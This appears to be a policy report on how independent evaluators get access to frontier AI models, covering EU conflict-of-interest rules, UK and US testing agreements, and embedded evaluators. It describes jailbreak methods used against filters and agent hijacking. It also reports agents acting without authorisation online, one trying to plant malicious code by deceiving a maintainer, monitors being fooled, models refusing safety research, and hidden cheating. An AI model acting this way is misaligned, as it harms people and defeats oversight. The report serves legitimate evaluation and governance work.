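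Both agencies therefore decide in advance how to treat most of an expert's ties, while under Article 3 the Commission decides case by case. This flexibility helps when experts are scarce, but it makes decisions harder to predict and easier to challenge. A provider that loses a case can ask why the Commission accepted one expert's consultancy contract and rejected another's.

The medicines agency's approach to experts' past jobs would suit AI evaluations well, because it would keep people away from their former employer's models while still making some use of their skills.

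### Objections and dismissal

Providers may submit "reasoned observations" if they believe an expert does not meet the Act's criteria. CCIA Europe had asked for a formal right to object, pointing out that a provider may know things the Commission does not, such as an expert's links with a competitor or involvement in a past lawsuit.

The regulation does not specify when the Commission must tell a provider who the experts are, or whether the evaluation stops while the Commission considers an objection. The right to object is of little use to a provider that learns the experts' names only after they have read its source code.

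Under Article 3(6), the Commission may dismiss an expert for any of three reasons:

- A material change in the expert's ties casts serious doubt on their independence.
- The expert fails to keep confidential information adequately protected.
- A provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The last of these contains a drafting mistake. It refers to observations submitted under paragraph 4, which is about protecting and deleting data. The right to submit observations is in paragraph 5. A court would almost certainly read this as paragraph 5, because the provision makes no sense otherwise, but the Commission should correct it.

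The standard of proof is a more serious problem. Suppose a provider finds a conference programme from last year that lists the expert as an adviser to a competitor. The listing is good reason for suspicion, but it does not prove "unequivocally" that the expert lacks independence, since the work may have been brief or the programme wrong. The provider cannot demand the expert's bank statements to check.

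EU judges have rejected a similar burden of proof for medicines. *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) summarises a case about Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The court held that the medicines agency must itself ensure that its experts have no conflict of interest, rather than make the company prove an expert's bias. It annulled the refusal to authorise the drug. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), the court found that an overlap of functions can compromise impartiality, however the expert behaves.

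The Commission has the same general duty of impartiality, so complying with Article 3(6) may not be enough to protect its decisions. If it fined a provider on the basis of an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest, a court could annul the fine even if the provider had not "unequivocally" proved the conflict. ICCL cited the Hopveus case when it warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial.

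A late discovery can also cause delays. Three days before the ruling, a group of neurology experts had advised the medicines agency on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency annulled that advice after the ruling, and Pink Sheet's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reports that this delayed the drug's approval. An AI evaluation might be harder to repeat than a meeting, because the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

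The Commission can avoid most of this by giving providers the experts' names and declarations before access begins, with a few days to respond. It should then investigate any reasonable doubt about an expert's independence itself. In an emergency, it could start at once but give the first tasks to people whose independence nobody is likely to dispute.

### Keeping competitors' secrets apart

Appointed experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, protected from alteration and available to the Commission. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits them from revealing professional secrets, even after their work has ended.

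CCIA Europe worried that one expert could evaluate the models of several competing providers and leak secrets unintentionally. An evaluator who has seen how one company filters its training data might give away the method to a competitor through a casual question, such as "Why don't you remove duplicates before this step?" The association also feared that providers advised by the same expert would end up with the same security weaknesses.

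Banning experts from evaluating more than one provider would go too far. If the Commission needed two specialists in reading activations for each of five providers, it would have to find ten instead of two. It would also lose people who could compare the models directly and might notice that a weakness in one also exists in another.

The risk to trade secrets depends on what the experts see. An expert learns little that a competitor could use from a model's answers alone, but may learn a great deal from its training code. The Commission could therefore use the same people to test outputs at several companies, but different people to inspect each company's training methods. Evaluators who can work through secure hardware may not need to see the secrets.

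If an expert leaks a secret, Article 3 allows the Commission to end the appointment but does not provide for a fine. Dismissal is a weak deterrent for someone whose work is nearly finished. The provider might still have a claim under national trade secret laws, but an accidental hint like the one above would be very hard to prove.

### Past and future jobs

In April, Uuk proposed detailed rules on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators should have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose models, including research funding, donated computing and seats on advisory boards. Their close family's current interests would also count.

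Uuk suggested a transition period for past ties. Until 2 August 2028, people could move directly from a provider to evaluating models for the Commission, with no restrictions based on their old job. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude a candidate. The Commission would also consider any ties in the two years before that to the provider under evaluation, but these would not necessarily exclude the candidate.

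The transition period would attract engineers whom the Commission badly needs. But it would also let people evaluate a company's model days after leaving the company, perhaps judging safeguards they had designed. Article 3 handles this better because it requires the Commission to consider at least the past 12 months. The Commission could get most of the transition period's benefit by letting recent employees evaluate other companies' models from the start.

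Uuk also wanted to bar evaluators from working for providers, or forming other ties with them, for 12 months after their appointment. Otherwise an evaluator might write a favourable report in the hope of a job. The food authority offers a precedent for some control over later jobs, since its own employees need clearance for paid work for two years after they leave.

The regulation does not restrict which jobs evaluators take later or require them to report those jobs. This is odd, because the outside advisers who read the Commission's file on a provider's behalf do have to report theirs.

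However, a full 12-month bar would burden people who do short evaluations. A specialist who worked for the Commission for one month would have to avoid the main employers in the field for a year. An organisation such as Apollo Research could not agree to test any provider's new model during that time. A bar that only stopped experts from joining the provider they evaluated would remove the most obvious temptation and restrict them much less.

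The Commission should also require evaluators to report any talks about a new job that they have during their appointment. Members of the medicines agency's committees must tell the agency immediately if they intend to join a company, and the agency then stops their work. This rule would work well alongside a narrow bar, because evaluators are most tempted to please a future employer while they are still writing the report.

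The final regulation meets some of the criticisms that the Future of Life Institute and CCIA Europe made of the March draft.

| Criticism | Made by | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts need not declare their interests | Future of Life Institute | Met, but publication is not required for evaluators from outside the panel |
| The list of ties leaves out research funding, donated computing and advisory posts | Future of Life Institute | Partly met, through the declaration |
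| Nothing stops an evaluator from joining a provider afterwards | Future of Life Institute | Not met |
| Providers cannot object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Partly met, with a very high standard of proof |
| One expert may see several competitors' secrets | CCIA Europe | Not met, though the Commission must consider previous appointments |
| The check on experts' security is too weak | CCIA Europe | Partly met: the Commission must assess security protocols but need not reject anyone |
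| Experts need not delete data when they finish | CCIA Europe | Met, without a deadline |

### Three candidates

Suppose the Commission wants to evaluate a model from a company called Alder, whose main competitor is Birch. Three people apply to serve as experts. One left Alder 18 months ago, another is under contract to test models for Birch, and the third is an academic whose university group uses computing time donated by Alder. The table shows how the other sets of rules would apply to them by analogy.

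| Candidate | Medicines agency | Food authority | Future of Life Institute's proposal, after August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Alder employee | Excluded from work on Alder's models for another 18 months | Excluded for another six months | The Commission considers the old job but may appoint |
| Evaluator under contract to Birch | Normally excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Academic with computing time from Alder | May take part, but not lead the work | Allowed if private funding is at most 25% of the research budget | Excluded while the donation lasts |

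Under Article 3, the Commission could appoint **the former employee**. The job ended before the 12-month minimum period began, but the Commission can still consider it, and a declaration covering five years would reveal it. Whether the appointment is suitable depends more on the candidate's history with Alder than on when the job ended. Someone who helped to train Alder's model, still owns shares in the company or left after a bitter dispute should not evaluate the model. Someone who worked on an unrelated product and has sold their shares might be acceptable, but it would be safer to have them evaluate Birch's model instead.

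The evaluator under contract to Birch is a worse choice, even though Article 3 does not automatically exclude them. Birch would benefit from a damaging report on Alder, and the evaluator may want Birch to renew the contract. The evaluator would also learn Alder's secrets while working for its competitor. Given the Hopveus ruling, Alder would have a strong case in court even if the evaluator behaved perfectly. A panel member could hardly have such a contract.

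Ending the contract the day before the appointment would not solve the problem, because the Commission must still take the contract into account for at least a year afterwards. If nobody else has the necessary skill, the Commission could use this person much as the medicines agency uses an expert witness. They could explain how to design a test without seeing Alder's confidential material or helping to write the findings.

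This would exclude many of the most experienced testers, because even an unpaid evaluator usually signs a contract with the provider on access and secrecy. The Commission should distinguish testers who depend on a provider's money from those who have only agreed to keep its secrets.

**The academic** is the hardest case. Article 3 does not name donated computing, which might still count as a shared resource, or as a contract if the university signed terms to receive it. The panel's form asks about non-financial support, so the academic would probably have to declare the donation.

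The decision should depend on how much the academic's work relies on the donation. Suppose the group's annual research budget is €400,000, including €80,000 worth of computing from Alder. That is 20%, which is below the food authority's limit if the group has no other private funding. If the computing made up €150,000 of the same budget, the share would be 37.5%. Losing it might then end the group's main project, and the academic could worry about that even if Alder never made a threat.

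However, the percentage can be a poor measure of the group's dependence on the company. A small donation may be essential if no other computer is powerful enough for the group's experiments, while a large one matters less if a public computing centre could replace it. The Commission could appoint the academic if the group first switched to another source of computing, ideally a public one. If that is impossible, the academic could still evaluate a model from a company that does not supply the group's computing.

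## What access have the British and American institutes obtained by agreement?

Britain and the United States have tested far more AI models than the European Commission has, but neither has a law like Article 92. Their institutes get access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies, so the companies strongly influence what the testers see and for how long.

### From a summit to the first joint tests

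Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the British institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025. In an interview in The Star, Sunak says that companies can't be left to assess their own work.

However, AISI has no statutory authority to make companies hand over models before release, as the MP Charlie Maynard pointed out at a hearing on 8 July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, did not dispute this and agreed that Britain cannot stop a release either.

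In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models. The American institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The two institutes published their first joint tests of unreleased models late that year. In November, they reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, the American team got past its built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. In December, they reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Both findings came from the models' outputs.

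By October 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### What the companies opened up in 2025

The most detailed descriptions of the institutes' access come from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe tests of safeguards, mainly filters.

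| | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards removed | Yes, with some removed | Yes, from unprotected to fully protected |
| Unreleased versions of the filters | Yes | Yes |
| Signals from the filters | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | The filters' scores |
| Internal documents | Rules on biological misuse | Detailed rules, the design of the safeguards and known weaknesses |
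| Weights, activations or source code | Not listed | Not listed |

The signals from the filters save testers a lot of time. An ordinary attacker whose request fails learns only that something blocked it, but a tester who sees the filter's score fall from, say, 0.95 to 0.70 after changing a few words knows that the change helped and can build on it. The monitor's written reasoning is even more informative because it can show which part of a request aroused suspicion.

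AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI built special versions for the tests, switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

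AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by repairing parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. Several of the vulnerabilities came from how OpenAI had connected the parts of its product, and they let harmful material pass in or out without triggering a filter. Testers with access only to the model could not have found these.

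By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack worked. The institute's success doesn't mean that a criminal could have done the same, because a criminal would not have seen the monitor's reasoning or had an account that OpenAI had agreed not to ban.

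CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

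Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters for models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that they could get material past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke them into fragments that looked harmless. One universal jailbreak encoded the whole exchange so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. The testers built a program that improved a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak.

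The companies wrote these accounts, and both wanted to present the partnerships as a success. But they admitted specific faults in their products, which makes the accounts more credible. The accounts are weaker evidence about problems the companies did not fix, because they contain hardly any examples.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it aims to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems safer. The second aim gives companies a reason to cooperate, since they get expert testing and can fix faults before criminals find them. A company expecting a fine would have less reason to disclose its known weaknesses.

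Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The institute tested whether Sonnet 4.5 and an early copy of Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though both models often refused to work on such research. A week is a short time to establish that a model will not sabotage anything, though it may be enough to find a jailbreak.

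### The tests of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

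The AI Security Institute found a significant improvement in performance on simulated cyberattacks that require many steps. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

AISI also found that models can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. A company that limits testers' computing power may therefore make its model look less capable than it is. Agreements should cover computing power as well as the number of days of access.

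At the July hearing, Maynard argued that the recent tests were inadequate. AISI had been unable to verify that GPT-5.5's safeguards worked in their final configuration. It had only interim results from a shortened test for Anthropic's Fable 5, which was meant for the public, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated the models and offered to send the committee a fuller account.

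Both could be right. AISI can measure a model's capabilities without seeing the final version of its filters. But customers use the final version, and companies often change their filters until shortly before launch. If a company fixes a fault that AISI found but releases the model before AISI can test the fix, only the company knows whether it worked.

Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity task 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

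eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and identified no real harm.

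AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cybersecurity filters to find the limits of what the models could do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, but they show that an institute that tests less restricted models needs stronger barriers around its own computers. On 1 October, AISI described its security improvements and the work still to do.

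The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's programs depend on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. By then, customers had been using the model for weeks, and OpenAI had added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Early access to a model therefore does not guarantee that important findings will be ready before it goes on sale.

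### Has AISI ever held a leading company's weights?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists weights among what it gave the institutes, and no public account describes AISI holding the weights of a closed model. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a copy of a model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

Neither company mentions handing over weights, but this does not prove that none were handed over. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has been granted access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government could keep a transfer of weights secret for the same reasons. But both companies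 described their cooperation in detail and wanted credit for its depth, so they would probably have mentioned something as unusual as handing over a model.

AISI uses white-box methods in its research. In July 2025, it explained its work on "white box control", which uses a model's internals to detect bad behaviour. In October 2026, it published a study of biological AI models that work with proteins and have public weights. Their developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could undo it.

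So the institute has the skills to use weights, at least on open models. For closed models, it has had a different kind of deep access, which its Control Red Team has used to attack the monitoring systems that AI companies run internally and ordinary customers never see. This access is often more useful than weights for finding ways around safeguards, but it would be less useful for finding a model's hidden aim that the monitors are not set up to detect.

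### CAISI's agreements and classified tests

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it models with fewer safeguards or none. Specialists from other government agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

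The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) presents as a main feature of the new deals. A good test of whether a model can help to build a nuclear weapon may contain secret facts, so evaluators cannot send the questions to a company's ordinary servers. They can put them to the model in a classified environment, where the company need not see the questions or the answers.

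This does not mean that CAISI holds the weights. A company could install its model on a secure government network or run the model itself on computers approved for secret work, and NIST's announcement does not specify which. When tests are secret, company engineers without security clearance cannot study the results to fix the model, and outside researchers cannot check them.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to show the government their most capable models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that access can last up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The government can also help choose "trusted partners" that receive a model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure, but it cannot veto the launch. The order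 expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or permit, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order's 30 days is close to the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the EU's Code of Practice lists as appropriate for most evaluations. But the Code's figure is normally a minimum, while the order's is a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days would be within the order's limit.

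Nobody outside the arrangement can check what companies have agreed to. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration has completed the detailed framework but does not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models the framework covers, which thresholds apply or who the trusted partners are. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a process that may be classified. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but few to hide how much time evaluators get or whether they can switch off the filters.

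### An agreement reached under pressure

The Commerce Department has considerable power over companies even without a testing law. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it banned anyone who was not an American national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

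GovCon Wire, citing The Verge, attributes the ban to concern about possible jailbreaks. The department relaxed the ban on 26 June by letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and lifted it on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had made four commitments to the government, including one on access and evaluation before release. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that designated government partners would get expanded early access to both models.

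The department's letter cited Anthropic's promises as a basis for lifting the ban, including promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

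It is hard to call the expanded access voluntary in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could have refused, but two of its most important products were off the market. Export law gave the US government a strong bargaining position, but it did not define what evaluators could see or give Anthropic the procedural protections that EU law gives a provider. Britain has no comparable leverage over these companies, which are all American.

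### Models that governments do not have to ask for

When a company publishes a model's weights, any government can download them and test the model for as long as it wants. The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and these models are a major subject of CAISI's work.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. DeepSeek did not have to approve the test and could not prevent CAISI from publishing the result.

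CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, so readers might suspect bias in its evaluations of Chinese models. Open weights largely solve this problem, because anyone who doubts the figures can download the same model and repeat the test. Nobody outside the companies and the institutes can repeat a test of an unreleased version of Claude or GPT.

AISI has used open models to measure how long dangerous abilities remain exclusive to a few companies. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the trend holds, governments have perhaps half a year to prepare for each new hacking ability they find in a closed model. The joint British and American assessment in July 2026 also found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

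CAISI still cannot see DeepSeek's logs or internal test results. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes internal information about their safeguards, but no weights.

Government evaluators have the deepest access to open models. The greater drawback is that they normally get these models when everybody else does, so they cannot warn the developer before release. No company can fix copies that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for all its users within a day.

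### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some when they met in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to have an independent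 board committee meet by then to review compliance.

None of these commitments gives the government access to a model, its weights or its source code, or gives auditors a specific level of access. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on the 31st, and the audit itself has no completion date.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the question is still a good one. Financial auditors work to published standards and can lose their licences, while the accord only requires AI companies to hire someone. A company could meet the deadline whether its auditor reads its policies or retrains its model.

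The accord is more useful as a complement to CAISI's work than as a substitute. For example, an auditor could check whether a company fixed the faults that CAISI reported, if the company let the auditor see the reports. The White House has also considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it makes them binding, it should first decide what the auditors must be able to see.

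### Attempts to compel access

The most ambitious American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to provide their code, training data and weights on request. Those who refused could not deploy their systems, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they did.

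The bill would give the American government a clearer right to model weights than the AI Act gives the Commission, since Article 92 does not mention weights. It would also make the department a target for thieves, because the department might hold the weights of every leading American model in one place. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. The administration was still relying on voluntary commitments in December 2026, which strongly suggests that the bill has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

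Earlier American rules required developers to disclose information rather than give access to their models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not entitle the state to test their models.

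China has gone further, although mainly to control what chatbots say. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. They also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give "necessary" technical and data support. They do not mention source code or weights, though an inspector could probably argue that this obligation covers both. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions.

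Narayan told MPs that, to the minister's knowledge, no statute gave any country outside the United States access to models before deployment. China's rules seem to be at least a partial exception, but they give China no access to unreleased models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which were Narayan's main concern. Of the rules described here, only the EU's are both in force and explicit about source code. Article 92 names source code, but weights appear only in the Commission's implementing regulation.

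### When a company says no

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although American government bodies had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

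Anthropic did not publicly explain its refusal. The incident during AISI's tests in July might have made the company more cautious, but the incident also involved OpenAI's model, and OpenAI still gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra. American export policy is another possible reason. The refusal was temporary, since AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but AISI had no legal means of contesting it.

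This weakens the British government's main argument for the voluntary approach. Narayan told MPs that companies work with AISI because of its expertise, and that Britain should be careful about replacing a method that works. AISI does have that expertise, and other countries have not obtained the same access, but its expertise did not decline between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Narayan had also called Britain's access "very tenuous".

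In July, the House of Commons science committee also warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

Refusals can also bias the public record. A company has the strongest reason to withhold a model when it expects an embarrassing result or has no time to fix problems that testing finds. If companies do this even occasionally, the models AISI tests will look safer on average than those companies release. It is impossible to check whether this happens because the government does not disclose which models AISI receives.

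Access alone would not satisfy all the critics. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan's list of companies that give AISI their closed models before release does not include xAI. A right to test Grok would have helped only if AISI had looked for this problem and someone could have acted on what it found.

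Ministers have moved away from legislation and then partly back towards it. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark promised a law on AI when asked about compulsory testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, Narayan said only that legislation might be part of the answer. By August 2026, the government had not committed to legislating.

The voluntary approach has clear advantages in speed and cooperation. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, while the Commission had not opened any Article 92 evaluations four months after its enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI's engineers met the British testers weekly and built special versions of the product for them. The Commission can demand access and fine a provider that withholds it, but it would struggle to compel this kind of cooperation.

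A law need not end this cooperation. Britain could leave AISI's agreements in place and let the institute demand access only when a company refuses it or offers too little time. Most companies would probably prefer to keep negotiating. The law would have to specify what companies must provide because, as eWeek points out, testing a model alone is very different from testing an agent with passwords, tools and internet access.

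Such a law would work only on companies that want to sell in Britain. A company could delay its British launch, and if the US government banned the export of a model, the company could not obey both governments. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so companies would have less to lose by staying out. The law would still have some force, because leaving would be costly for a company that already has many British customers.

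The government could start without legislation. After each major release, it could publish whether AISI received the model beforehand, for how many days and with which safeguards switched off. The commercial reasons for secrecy are much weaker once a model is on sale. Parliament also needs this information. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting the committee needed for its inquiry into AI.

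## Should evaluators work inside the companies?

When AISI or CAISI gets early access to a model, it normally receives a nearly finished version shortly before customers do. Embedded evaluators would instead work inside the company for an extended period and have much the same access as an employee. The European Commission's definition requires them to be qualified, independent and external to the provider, which distinguishes them from the company's own safety team.

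### What a test of the finished model misses

A misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could do damage while only its developer is using it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. It also argues that no test of a final version could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

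METR had already done some of this work by then. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR could not have reached this second conclusion from released models alone, because it depends on what a company's investigators can see.

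For the same study, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving agent to test the software that monitors Anthropic's real agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that models would find it very hard to fool the monitors, because models still did their hard thinking in writing, where monitors could read it. METR made that judgement before AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra's silent problem-solving, so someone should now repeat the exercise.

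A company can discover an incident just by preparing records for an outsider. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company might have found the fourth case without METR, but it had already published its results and had less reason to look again.

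Evaluators inside a company can also examine training decisions that are hard to detect in the finished model. Suppose engineers catch a model cheating on programming tasks and penalise any written reasoning that mentions cheating. The model may then cheat as often as before without writing about it, so it would look more honest to a tester. The training records would show the penalty, and the engineers could explain why they chose it.

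### From promises to pilots

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, days after it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

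The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI, replied within a week. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, which may publish their disagreements.
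- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

More than 200 people have signed, according to *Governance*, a web page of Transluce, the non-profit research lab that founded and chairs the forum. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Miles Brundage of the EU's scientific panel. Staff of METR, Transluce and FAR.AI also signed, all in a personal capacity. Their organisations would benefit from wider access, but the staff also know from experience which restrictions hinder their work.

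On 22 September, OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. Constantin points out that the company named no partner and set no terms, and that it now spoke of bringing evaluators into its offices only for the most sensitive work. OpenAI gave details on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its partners.

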